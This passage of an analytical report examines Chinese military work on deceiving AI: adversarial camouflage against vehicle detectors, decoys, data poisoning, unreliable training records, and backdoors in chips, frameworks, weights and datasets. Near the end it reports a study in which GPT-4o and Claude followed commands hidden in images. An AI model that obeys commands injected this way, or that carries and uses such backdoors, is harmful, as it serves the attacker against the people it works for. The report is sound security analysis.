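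Averaging favours patterns that work from many sides, but it can rank a pattern that fails from some sides above one that hides the car from all of them. Suppose there are four views and the detector reports a car whenever the score is above 0.6. Pattern A scores 0.1 from the left and 0.9 from the other three sides, an average of 0.7. Pattern B scores 0.5 from every side and hides the car completely, so the program correctly ranks it above A. Pattern C scores 0.1 from the left and right and 0.7 from the front and rear, so the detector would still find the car from two sides. But the program would rank C above B because its average is only 0.4.

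The real pattern also worked better from some directions than from others. In one test at medium distance, it worked in 92% of cases from one 45-degree sector and in 69% from another.

Requiring a smooth pattern lowered the success rate by only 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points on the four detectors tested. Wang and colleagues say the result looks natural to people, but they report no test with human observers.

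### From the simulator to a toy car

The program used the weights of only one detector, YOLO-V3, and Wang and colleagues then tried the pattern on four others. For the physical test, they put a printed version on a toy car and photographed it 144 times with a phone, from eight directions and three distances in three surroundings. The table shows how often each detector still found the car and labelled it correctly. The "best older pattern" is an earlier method that Wang and colleagues extended to cover the whole car.

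| Detector | Simulated, plain car | Simulated, best older pattern | Simulated, FCA pattern | Toy car, plain | Toy car, FCA pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO-V5 | 92.1% | 60.5% | 32.1% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 51.4% | 34.0% | 88.9% | 24.3% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 78.5% | 29.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 52.1% | 30.8% | 96.5% | 29.2% |

In simulation, the pattern cut detection by 52 to 60 points. On the toy car, it held up well against three of the four detectors. YOLO-V5, the newest, still found the toy in 94 of the 144 photographs, so the pattern lost almost half of its effect against that detector. This result would matter most to an army planning to use such a pattern, since an enemy is more likely to have a recent detector than an old one.

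All four detectors and YOLO-V3 were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The NUDT radar tests had the same flaw, since the attacker's model and the target were trained on the same images. A military detector would be trained on other pictures, many of them taken from the air, and might rely on different features. As in the radar studies, any wrong label counts as a success, even if the detector only mistakes the car for a bus.

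Wang and colleagues tried to make the pattern transfer better to unknown detectors by retraining it on the pictures in which it had failed. Success against YOLO-V5 rose by up to 2.4 points, but success against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN fell slightly every time.

### Camouflage that changes with its surroundings

A newer system, CephCam, takes up the problem of human observers, which the FCA team left open. Researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities published it in *Nature Communications* on 26 October 2026. According to SecurityLab's Russian news report *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* (2026), cameras read the colours of the surroundings, and screens on the vehicle display a pattern that matches them and misleads detectors. Both universities are civilian, though SASTIND supports them, so CephCam is weaker evidence of the PLA's intentions than FCA.

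The experiments covered six kinds of surroundings, including forest, desert, snow and night scenes, with 1,000 images for each. Copying the background colours helped to hide a car from people but didn't reliably hide it from neural networks. Patterns designed only to fool networks could look so odd that they attracted attention. CephCam did better than the other methods at avoiding detectors while matching the background. When 112 volunteers searched pictures for the cars, they found fewer with CephCam than with the strongest alternatives, and took longer.

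Here too, a pattern computed against one detector worked less well against others. The researchers improved the results by computing it against several detectors at once. They then built a prototype on a 1:12 model of an off-road vehicle. The prototype relied on an outside server with ten graphics cards for the heavy calculations. A full-size version would need either a data link, which an enemy might detect or jam, or a lot of computing power on board. Its screens would also use power and give off heat.

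### Counter-AI warfare

PLA writers first discussed the deception of AI as a risk of using it. In a May 2020 list of dangers in military AI, *PLA Daily* (解放军报, 2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to "poisonous data" (有毒数据). The following April, an article in *PLA Daily* (2021) predicted that deception with data would come to target machines as well as people. Its historical example was the Normandy landings. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A program that predicted landings from bombing patterns would presumably have expected the Allies to land at Calais, as the Germans did.

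Not everyone who wrote about deception had yet considered exploiting the weaknesses of trained models. In July 2021 Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong discussed drones and counter-drone warfare in *PLA Daily*. Their examples were Iran's capture of an American drone by electronic deception in 2011 and Israel's use of drones to lure Syrian radars into switching on in 1982. Neither trick depends on such weaknesses.

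*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), an article for the American outlet Defense One, summarises a scheme for attacking AI that *PLA Daily* set out in May 2025 in a series on intelligentized warfare. The newspaper divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable way to defeat it was to attack all three at once.

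Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples and changing how a vehicle appears to sensors. Coatings and emitters can imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures and the vibration of its engine, and a convincing imitation would fool a person too.

Attacks on algorithms use logical tricks and specially made inputs. One aim is to confuse the reward signals that guide an AI, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. That would work best against a system that is still learning, because a trained model's weights normally stay fixed in use and it no longer needs rewards to choose its actions. The FCA pattern is partly an attack on algorithms and partly an attack on data, because it changes a vehicle's appearance to exploit what a model has learned.

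*PLA Daily* calls physical or cyber strikes on data centres and their links "hard kill" attacks on computing power. In a "soft kill" attack, the attacker floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's computers. A jammer that created thousands of false bright spots would add work for radar software that picks out such spots and then classifies each one, but it would probably overwhelm people sooner than computers. An analyst who needs 30 seconds to check each spot would take more than eight hours to check 1,000.

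A newspaper series isn't binding doctrine, but the scheme does not seem to be only one author's idea. Singer and Graham also cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the soft-kill methods. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media in English, reports that a January 2026 *People's Daily* article on electronic warfare includes AI-generated decoys among the countermeasures.

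Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that *PLA Daily* described the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as the first to use AI throughout operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. If the PLA expects to face such a system, it has good reason to feed it false targets.

### The Zhurihe exercise and other drills

Singer and Graham describe this kind of deception in an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training ground in Inner Mongolia, where the Red force faced the Blue force, which plays the enemy in PLA exercises. Red's commander had set out decoy guns, along with false signatures of units and troops that he called "professional stand-ins". Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting took them for real. Blue opened fire at night and seemed to destroy Red's artillery, but by firing it gave away its own positions.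 When Blue started to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the fight and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

Outsiders cannot check this account. The PLA ran the exercise and its controllers decided which guns counted as destroyed, so the story almost certainly rests on PLA media alone. Singer and Graham give no date, no number of decoys and no details of Blue's AI. Human gunners have often shot at dummy guns too, so without a comparable fight in which Blue aimed without AI, readers cannot tell whether the software made Blue easier to fool.

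The winning method was also old. Nothing in the account suggests that Red used a computed pattern or knew anything about Blue's model. The AI that failed presumably belonged to the PLA itself, so the story, if accurate, is as much a warning about Chinese targeting software as a success for Chinese deception. Taiwan's navy is interested in the weaknesses of such software. An article on PLA wargaming in its journal, *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), lists "counter-AI" interference among its themes.

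The other drill that Singer and Graham describe was defensive. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its training, and its pilots had to tell them apart. This skill is useful whether or not software has made the first selection of targets. The drill, too, appears to be known only from PLA reports. A 2024 Chinese study proposes a way for unmanned submarines to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when they attack a ship.

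*这群隐真示假的“伪装兵”* (Zhu, Liao and Ni, 2026), a long *PLA Daily* feature, reports on a visit to an army brigade's camouflage unit, which still works mostly with nets, smoke and dummy targets. The soldiers needed 33 hours to hide a command post and several vehicles in a mountain forest. They then inspected the result with a drone carrying an infrared camera and found that the site matched its surroundings. This account also rests on PLA media alone, and the feature is meant to inspire its readers. But it includes failures, which a newspaper of this kind has little reason to invent.

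One concerned sensors. The unit had hidden a position behind white smoke from dozens of old canisters, and was pleased with the result until the exercise directors showed footage from an infrared reconnaissance aircraft. The footage clearly showed warm engines, soldiers' bodies and the outline of the command post. On another occasion, wind opened a gap in the smoke, and the opponent picked up important information before the soldiers could close the gap.

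In a third failure, the directors recognised a fake artillery position at once. The soldiers had put great effort into building the dummies but didn't know how far apart real guns stand or where the ammunition and shelters go. The unit has since studied the layouts, dimensions and radar signatures of real equipment.

Zhu, Liao and Ni don't mention any test against recognition software. The unit could easily add one by running a few neural-network detectors on the video its drone already records. That would show whether a net that satisfies a sergeant also hides a truck from those detectors.

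### What Chinese firms sell

Singer and Graham also describe a growing industry in camouflage and decoys. Huaqin Technology markets multispectral camouflage, which hides an object from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras at the same time. Yangzhou Spark offers nets, suits, coatings and smoke generators, as well as devices that imitate a vehicle's signature. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that creates false radar targets.

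Singer and Graham call these counter-AI products. Most would have had buyers long before AI, since nets and inflatable radars also deceive human analysts. The performance claims come from the firms, and a product's listing in a catalogue doesn't show that the PLA has bought it.

Software firms' work is closer to the research on adversarial examples. RealAI's RealSafe automatically builds inputs designed to fool a model and measures how well the model resists them. Tencent Cloud and Qi'anxin sell tools that attack large models in tests or screen their inputs and outputs. The firms market these tools as protection. Singer and Graham argue that the tools also build skill in attacking other people's models. This seems right, because a program that searches for a model's mistakes works the same way whoever owns the model.

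### Optimised patterns compared with nets and decoys

Neither the FCA paper nor the exercises show whether a computed pattern hides a vehicle better than a good net. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a plain car and other computed patterns, but not with standard military paint, a net, or a random pattern in the same colours. The Adelaide radar study shows why a random control matters, since random reflectors there had about a tenth of the effect of calculated ones. CephCam provides some evidence for computed patterns, because matching the background was not enough to hide a car from detectors. But besides matching colours, a net also covers a vehicle's outline and can blend into real vegetation.

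A more basic advantage of decoys is that their user can know almost nothing about the enemy's software, as long as they know the real vehicle well. If an inflatable launcher has the shape, heat and radar echo of a real one, any competent recogniser should label it "launcher", including one that the PLA has never seen, because a good decoy exploits what the model has learned correctly. An adversarial pattern exploits a particular model's mistake, which another model may not make.

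Decoys are useful even when they only partly succeed, whereas a camouflage pattern that fails leaves the vehicle in plain view. Suppose 10 real guns stand among 30 dummies, and the enemy's software keeps all the real guns and rejects half of the dummies. Of the 25 remaining targets, 40% are real. Even if the software rejected nine dummies in ten, almost a quarter of the enemy's shells would be wasted.

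**Other sensors** are a serious problem for a painted pattern. The FCA pattern exists only in visible light. Wang and colleagues didn't test it against infrared or radar, and there is no reason to expect a pattern computed from colours to hide a hot engine, any more than white smoke did. Multispectral materials address this, if they work as advertised. In *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, an article for the US Naval Institute's journal, Tangredi (2021) argues that commercial AI often can't overcome deceptive data, and that the American military should spend its money on sensors that can.

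**Distance** affected how well the pattern worked in simulated tests against YOLO-V5. The pattern almost always succeeded at close range, but its success rate fell to about 81% on average at a medium distance, then rose to 100% in nearly every direction at the greatest distance. That rise may be partly misleading, because the measure counts only cars that the detector had found without the pattern, and the detector probably found few at long range. Wang and colleagues also ran this test without any background and never angled the camera down by more than 50 degrees, whereas a satellite or drone may view a car from almost directly above.

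Image resolution limits how much detail of a pattern is visible from high up. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 9,000 pixels if each pixel represents 3 centimetres of ground, as it might from a low drone. At 30 centimetres per pixel, about what the best commercial satellites provide, it covers 90. Any detail smaller than a pixel blurs into its neighbours, so the designer can use much less detail. Dummy vehicles become harder to tell from real ones at low resolution, because both lose detail.

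Wang and colleagues report no trials in rain, fog or mud. Their closest test used partly hidden cars. In that test, the pattern worked in 62% to 79% of cases at the two longest of four distances and in at least 92% at the two shortest. Weather can also weaken ordinary camouflage, as the unit with the smoke discovered. Its soldiers could see the gap and close it, but nobody can tell by eye that a layer of dust has made an adversarial pattern ineffective.

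Repeated looks make all of this harder. Mask R-CNN missed the painted toy in 71% of photographs. If five looks were independent, it would miss the car every time in only

0.71⁵ ≈ 18% of cases.

For YOLO-V5 the figure is 0.5%. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real chance of evading detection is higher, but a drone circling a vehicle gets many more than five looks.

**Retraining** the detector may be the most effective counter to a fixed camouflage pattern. Once an enemy has photographs of painted vehicles and knows what they show, it can add them to its training data, much as in adversarial training. A distinctive pattern could then make the vehicles easier to detect, because few other objects carry it. The PLA would have to compute a new pattern and repaint its vehicles. Retraining helps less against decoys, because it works only if the sensor can pick up some difference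 between the dummy and the real vehicle.

Chinese writers expect radars to adapt even faster than that. Wu Zhijian (2026), in *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”*, a *PLA Daily* explainer from November, describes deep-learning radars that distinguish real targets from false signals and keep training during combat. Wu reports no trial, and the article mainly promotes the idea. An opponent's radar that worked this way would soon defeat many deceptions that rely on false echoes. But it would also be learning from signals that the PLA partly controls, so the PLA could gradually mistrain it.

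## Scarce, simulated and false training data

A model can learn the wrong things even if no enemy has poisoned its data. Chinese defence writers complain that the PLA has too little of its own data for training AI, and the PLA's newspaper admits that some units hide their failures.

### Why military data are short

China has not fought a war in more than four decades. Authors in Bresnick's survey worry that the PLA therefore lacks the combat data it needs to train intelligent weapons. Records from the last war, against Vietnam in 1979, would hardly help, because they predate the sensors used with today's models. The developers of Russia's Lancet drone could improve its recognition with footage from the front, but Chinese developers have no such footage from their own forces.

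Exercises are the obvious substitute for combat data, but some authors note that they lack the scale and intensity of real combat, so a system may behave differently in war. Science and Technology Daily (2015) reported that the directors of air-defence exercises had long found data hard to obtain. For one exercise that year, a team built 78 sets of collection equipment, 20 wireless transmitters and seven simulated munition trajectories. A computer then combined the troops' real movements with simulated fire and judged the results in real time. Such a system can record where everyone was, but a program decides which shots hit, so a model trained on those results learns the programmers' assumptions about missiles.

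Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy write that some military data exist only on paper. This leads to inaccuracies and keeps other parts of the military from training systems on the records. Other authors say the PLA keeps poor track of its data and doesn't make them visible to its own organisations or to suppliers. A firm building a ship-recognition system might never learn that a fleet already has the pictures it needs. Sharing data between services and combining radar, camera and sonar data are also difficult. These difficulties limit accuracy as well as the amount of data, because a navy radar track and an air force photograph of the same ship would together identify it more reliably than either alone.

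Labels are a further problem, because nobody may know the correct ones in battle. Some of the Chinese authors argue that the complexity of combat, the fog of war and enemy deception make it hard to label battle data credibly. If 10 real guns stand among 30 dummies, an analyst who labels all 40 as guns will mislabel 30 of them, with no way to inspect them up close and correct the error.

Wang and colleagues at RAND studied articles from January 2024 to July 2025, after the period Bresnick covered, and found PLA researchers still describing a shortage of real-world data and poor integration of the data they have. Sensors are limited underwater, and there are few datasets of the underwater environment. Real data on complex air combat may be too scarce for training. Wang and colleagues expect exercises and the fielding of AI systems to be the PLA's best sources of new data.

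### MSTAR and its Chinese replacement

Because data on radar targets are scarce, Chinese researchers working on target recognition long relied on the American MSTAR collection. NUDT used it for its first reflector attacks and its audit of background clutter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) find in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies on radar target recognition, Chinese and foreign, still use it. MSTAR contains few of the vehicles that Taiwanese or American forces drive.

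MSTAR has 14,557 images, and modern networks classify almost 99% of the standard test images correctly. But the test has only about 240 images of each type, mostly of one vehicle on similar grass. The results show quite precisely how well a model recognises that vehicle in that place, but for predicting how well it would recognise other vehicles of the same type elsewhere, the images are closer to one example than to 240 independent ones.

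Liu and colleagues, all at NUDT, built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. The new set covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and trucks. A drone carried the radar over five kinds of surroundings: a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and stony sand. The radar pointed down at four angles between 15 and 60 degrees and used two bands, with a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres. The project took nearly two years. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four more months on the labels.

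ATRNet-STAR's published total is 194,324 images, 13 times as many as in MSTAR. That total includes almost every picture in two coordinate systems, and each view of a vehicle in four polarizations (combinations of the directions in which the outgoing and returning radar waves oscillate). In one coordinate system and one polarization, ATRNet-STAR has about 24,000 images, 1.7 times as many as MSTAR, so its main advantage is variety.

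That variety let Liu and colleagues change one condition at a time between training and testing. They tried ten classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a strong general-purpose network, and of the best classifier in each test.

| Change between training and test | Training images | ConvNeXt | Best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| None, but 50 types and fewer images | 18,071 | 81.6% | 85.2% |
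| Other radar band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Other polarizations | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angles | 24,361 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 18,636 | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| From simple to complex surroundings | 19,584 | 16.5% | 33.6% |

Changing the radar band reduced accuracy only slightly, but changing the viewpoint or surroundings reduced it severely for most of the models. In woodland, ConvNeXt was 4.2% accurate, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 types. The NUDT audit of MSTAR had found that a smaller version of ConvNeXt relied more on the background than any other model tested, so a large drop in accuracy in new surroundings would be expected. HDANet, the best model in the woodland test, also learns to separate the vehicle from the ground, but it still got two out of three images wrong.

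Smaller training sets explain some of the drop, but probably not much. The second row of the table has fewer training images than any other row and more types to tell apart, yet ConvNeXt still reached 81.6%.

The 96.4% in the first row may itself be too generous. Liu and colleagues put a random 70% of the images into the training set. If they drew the images one by one, the chance that a test image has at least one companion in the training set, showing the same vehicle at the same moment in another polarization, is

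1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%.

In another respect, the tests are harsher than practice, because a developer would train on every kind of terrain available. The 33.6% is therefore better read as a warning about terrain missing from the training data than as a forecast for a fielded system. ATRNet-STAR leaves out many other conditions too, since the team flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, and kept the vehicles apart from each other. The team also dropped some of the vehicles an army would most want to find, because they were too well hidden to label.

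More data of the same kind would improve accuracy only slowly. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of the training set, accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time the number of images doubled. If going from 5,000 to 10,000 images adds five points, the next five points take another 10,000 images, and the five after that take another 20,000.

### Making a few data go further

**Simulated echoes** are one way to make radar images without flying a radar. A program starts from a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle and divides its surface into small pieces. For each viewing direction, it calculates how the radar pulse reflects from every piece, including bounces between surfaces such as the hull and the turret, then combines the echoes into an image. The labels are always correct, and the vehicle can be one the PLA has never been able to obtain. Liu and colleagues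 list several simulated sets, including SARSIM, with 21,168 images made from 14 computer models, and IRIS-SAR, with 63,900 images of 355 types.

Simulated images still differ from real ones in their background, their speckle and the way the target scatters the pulse. Shortcuts can increase these differences. For example, researchers often imitate a partly hidden vehicle by setting a patch of the image to zero. In real images, a building may cast a shadow over the vehicle, and nearby trees add their own echoes.

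Liu and colleagues don't measure how much these differences reduce accuracy. The best indication from NUDT is indirect and comes from the attack experiments on the SAMPLE data set. The highest average success rate fell by nearly half when the attacker's network had learned from simulated images instead of measured ones, which suggests that networks trained on the two kinds of image learn quite different features. But the drop reflects how well attacks carry over from one network to another, and the loss in ordinary recognition could be larger or smaller.

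**Generated images** are new examples produced by a model trained on real images, such as the same truck from another side. The model can copy the look of real speckle, which is difficult to do with a simulator. But its version of any view missing from the training data is a guess, and ten thousand images generated from a hundred real ones add little information about the truck. Mistakes can also build up. Dong Jiwei, who runs the AI research institute of the Chinese firm Tongdun, told Science and Technology Daily (2025) that false content from a polluted model can become training data for later ones. Dong was talking about AI in general, but the same could happen if the PLA trained each generation of recognisers on the output of the last.

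**Transfer learning** starts with a network already trained on a related task with a larger collection. The early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and bright spots, need little change, so the developer mainly adjusts the later layers on the small military set. Liu and colleagues trained networks on ATRNet-STAR and then adapted them to three other radar collections with five images per class. These networks did much better on vehicles and aircraft than networks first trained on ordinary photographs, but hardly better on ships. A civilian collection is therefore useful to the military, because a network trained on images of delivery vans may need fewer images of missile launchers.

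One common approach to **learning from few examples** trains a network on many small exercises, each with a handful of images from a few classes. The network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images of the same type. Given five pictures of a new vehicle, it averages their lists and assigns later images to the type with the nearest average. With radar, this approach is weak when the viewing angle changes. In the test with vehicles seen from other sides, no model scored above 29%, even with more than 18,000 training images covering a 60-degree sector. Five pictures from a single drone pass would cover a much narrower range of angles.

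**Pre-trained radar models** combine several of these ideas. For *SARATR-X* (2024), NUDT researchers gathered about 180,000 radar images of targets from existing collections. They trained a network on them without labels, by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in from the rest. The network learns how radar images are structured, and developers can then adapt it with relatively few labelled examples.

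In later NUDT tests, this pre-training helped most when the radar band changed and least when the surroundings did. With no change of conditions, SARATR-X classified 96.4% of the ATRNet-STAR test images correctly, compared with 86.8% for HiViT, the same type of network without the radar pre-training. With a change of radar band, the scores were 89.2% and 70.7%. In new surroundings they were 19.5% and 15.8%, and in woodland SARATR-X did slightly worse than HiViT. The pre-training therefore reduced the need for labelled images but did little for the conditions that caused the worst failures. One likely reason is that the 180,000 images from public radar collections are mostly of ships and contain few trees. Liu and colleagues write that they have found no good way to deal with changes of scene and angle.

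Papers in Bresnick's survey also suggest supplementing scarce data with human knowledge, for instance as a machine-readable map of linked facts, and hiring commercial firms to process data. PLA researchers in the RAND study propose models with fewer parameters and common measurement rules for different systems. The common rules might help most, because they would make more of the PLA's existing records usable.

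### Records that hide failure

All of these remedies depend on the original records being true, and complaints about faked training in the PLA go back years. Gao Minsheng, a Taiwanese army major, wrote in *從中共內蒙閱兵探討實戰化訓練成效之研究* (2017) that China's drive for realistic training was meant to stop faking from being the norm. Gao was writing from a rival army, but the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily* (2018), was almost as harsh. It said that an army that wants to win must first fight fakery, and called fake training poisonous to combat power.

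A feature from August 2026, *“败绩清单”：一种亮堂堂的清醒*, describes a unit of the People's Armed Police in Zhejiang, a force that is separate from the PLA but also answers to the Central Military Commission. During an exercise, the opposing side jammed the unit's communications for almost 20 minutes and won. Li Hong, a company commander, wrote down the failure and pinned it to a public noticeboard. This surprised some of the soldiers, because units had usually dealt with such mistakes internally and not reported all of them upwards. Another commander, whose error had exposed his vehicles, hesitated for a day before recording it. According to the article, some units used to treat "zero problems" as an achievement and feared that admitting faults would lose them awards.

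The unit's leaders then made the list compulsory. Within three months it grew from six lines to 48 entries, and the unit had crossed off 35 of them as solved. The article presents this as a success, and it probably is. The list's growth also gives a rough idea of how much the earlier records had left out.

Accurate test data can still mislead if the tests were easier than combat. *PLA Daily* (2020) described the first firing test of a new truck-mounted gun in a brigade of the 74th Group Army. Only two of 20 rounds hit the target, far below the hit rate in the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer's technician pointed out that the brigade was firing at extreme range in extreme weather, at a target a quarter of the size used in the approval trials. The technician added that easier conditions should produce good data, but the brigade kept the conditions unchanged because it said it needed data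 close to combat. A model trained on the manufacturer's figures would have predicted far more hits than the brigade got.

The standard of judgement can also be out of date. *PLA Daily* (2021) described a gun crew that passed every camouflage inspection with a frame designed by one of its sergeants, until the examiners switched from ordinary photographs to infrared, which showed the engine. The earlier entries of "concealed" were honest, but they were accurate only for ordinary photographs.

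These articles describe hidden failures and easy tests more than invented numbers. The bluntest official language about invented numbers is in the military's disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025, which warn against "fabricated training results" (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). The warning shows that the leadership thinks the practice exists, but not how common it is. Lim also searched *PLA Daily* and found the phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Some of those articles may be about civilian statistics, since the search only counted uses of the phrase.

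### What false records do to a model

Suppose that drone crews complete their mission in 6 of 20 exercises under heavy jamming, and that their unit leaves 10 of the 14 failures out of its records. The database now shows 6 successes in 10, so a planning model trained on it will estimate a 60% chance of success when the true figure is 30%. A commander who wants to be 90% sure that at least one crew gets through will send three, because, if crews succeed or fail independently, the model gives

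1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

The true chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Testing the model on cases from the same reports would not reveal the mistake, since its predictions would match them well. More records wouldn't help either, because embellished results nearly all err on the favourable side, whereas typing errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. A model might even learn that jamming is fairly harmless, because units have most reason to leave out the failures that embarrass them most.

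Lim argues that the danger is greatest for decision aids that draw on readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records. Systems trained mainly on sensor data, such as target recognisers, are less exposed because people can't exaggerate a radar echo as they can a report. This is mostly right, but people still choose where to park the vehicles and write the labels. If a unit lines up clean trucks in an open field for the camera, the images are real but about as easy to recognise as MSTAR's.

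The PLA's newer data systems still rely partly on human reporting. In August 2026, *PLA Daily* described a staff officer of the 73rd Group Army entering each crew's scores into the military training information system after a live-fire test at sea. The system then produced a profile of every unit at the press of a button. If the officer had entered false scores, the profiles would have been wrong too, however good the software.

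The PLA is trying to make cheating harder. A Rocket Force regiment split up pairs of soldiers who do the same job, so that one took the test while the other, who knew where to look for weaknesses, acted as examiner. Another Rocket Force unit uses automated examiners, according to PLA Daily's *“AI考官”让违规动作无处遁形* (2026). When a corporal reached his twelfth pull-up, the machine announced that his movements were improper and would not be counted, and he asked for a review. Pull-ups are easy to define and film, but it is much harder for a machine to score how well a headquarters reacted to losing its communications.

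The US Army has bad records too. In *Dirty Data*, Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026), a group of army captains, examined 196,516 observations from the army's records of 4,097 bulldozers and found more than 82% of the observations useless. About 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies in their records, such as distance readings that went down. Many such errors can occur without anyone intending to deceive. A program can automatically reject a negative distance, but it can't easily reject a false score that is plausible.

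Chinese authorities recognise that careless data handling can damage AI. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Ministry of State Security called polluted training data a fundamental challenge to AI safety. Lim counted nine *PLA Daily* articles on the quality of data for AI in 2018 and 77 in 2025, including warnings that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets. But Lim found none that connected units' misreporting under political pressure to the models that will learn from their reports. Officers may not have seen the connection, or they may not be free to print it, because the purges are much of the reason they report good news. In either case, the PLA can't openly discuss how to correct for the misreporting.

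## Foreign software and models as a security risk

Even if no one had tampered with its training data, the PLA would depend on tools it did not write. American companies created the most widely used AI software, and Chinese military researchers have built on both American code and American models. A supplier, or someone who broke into its systems, could hide a backdoor in either.

### Where a backdoor could enter

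A dishonest designer or factory could sabotage the **chips** that do the arithmetic by adding a small circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular pattern of bits, then corrupts a result or halts the chip. An AI chip can have tens of billions of transistors, so few buyers could check one physically, and ordinary tests are very unlikely to hit the trigger. A 64-bit pattern has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

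**Frameworks** are the software libraries that developers use to build and train models, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Anyone can read their source code, but it is long and relies on many smaller packages. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to Python's public download site, under the same name as a package that PyTorch's test version needed. For about five days, people who installed that version on Linux also installed the attacker's package, which stole files from their computers. Reading PyTorch's own code would not have revealed the problem. An isolated military network would prevent such a theft, but it would not stop a malicious package from quietly changing how a model trains.

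**Pre-trained weights** save a developer most of the cost of training. Files in some weight formats can run commands as soon as a program opens them. Newer formats prevent this by holding only numbers, but those numbers can still contain a backdoor, such as one that makes the model label a tank as a truck when the tank has a certain painted patch. Nobody can tell what 13 billion weights do by reading them, so inspectors have to test the model's behaviour without knowing what triggers the backdoor.

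Adapting the model to a new task may not remove the backdoor. One cheap method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls a crucial strategy for customising Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models. LoRA keeps each original table of weights W and adds a correction:

W' = W + BA.

In the 13-billion-weight version of Llama, a typical W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts only 81,920 new numbers, about 0.3% of that total. This can teach the model military vocabulary while leaving every original weight unchanged. If none of the training examples contains the trigger, the backdoor also produces no errors for training to correct.

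**Data sets** from the internet let outsiders contribute to the training. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 downloaded records are poisoned. An inspector who reads 500 of them at random will miss every poisoned one with probability

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

Even an inspector who finds one may take it for an ordinary mistake.

**Generated training text** consists of examples that another language model writes for the new one to learn from. Each sentence may look sensible even when the whole collection is slanted, for instance because it consistently overrates one type of air defence.

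### What Chinese military authors warn about

Wang and colleagues at RAND found several recent military articles on hidden code. Bai, Zhang and Fang wrote in 2024 that enemy operations might target potential backdoors in AI systems. That year Xie and colleagues at the PLA Army Research Institute developed a framework for rating how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are. In 2025 Yan, Tan and Huang discussed how to detect malicious code injected by an attacker, and Kang and Li of the PLA's Army Engineering University worried about attacks on computing centres and power plants.

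These articles are good evidence that PLA researchers take such attacks seriously. They are weaker evidence that the researchers worry about foreign suppliers, because RAND reports no call to give up PyTorch or foreign weights. The difference affects the remedy, because if the PLA replaced a foreign supplier with a Chinese one, an enemy could break into that one too.

According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study from the security firm Recorded Future, Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science in November 2023 listed the risks of using generative AI for defence technology intelligence, including data leakage, black-box algorithms and value bias. They also complained that China lacked language models designed for this work, and that state secrets were difficult to use as training data.

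A model can also be vulnerable without a backdoor. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment from a 2025 paper on attacks on military command systems and defences against them. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude followed the commands. Checking where a model came from would not stop this attack, because the commands are in the pictures.

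### Chinese frameworks

China has two well-known alternatives to the American frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle as open-source software in 2016, and Huawei released MindSpore, designed to work closely with its Ascend chips, in 2020. Both reduce the risk that a foreign company will withdraw or alter an essential tool. Chinese defence universities have lost other foreign software this way. In 2020 Harbin Institute of Technology lost access to MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations, after Washington put it on a trade blacklist. Nobody can take back a copy of PyTorch in the same way, though its users might lose access to security fixes.

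Switching to a Chinese framework takes work because developers often release new models for PyTorch first. A team that moves one to MindSpore has to convert it and check that it still gives the same answers. Switching also doesn't remove all foreign code, since both Chinese frameworks include foreign open-source components such as Google's Protocol Buffers. Ascend chips can run PyTorch through an adapter, so a system on Chinese hardware may still use an American framework.

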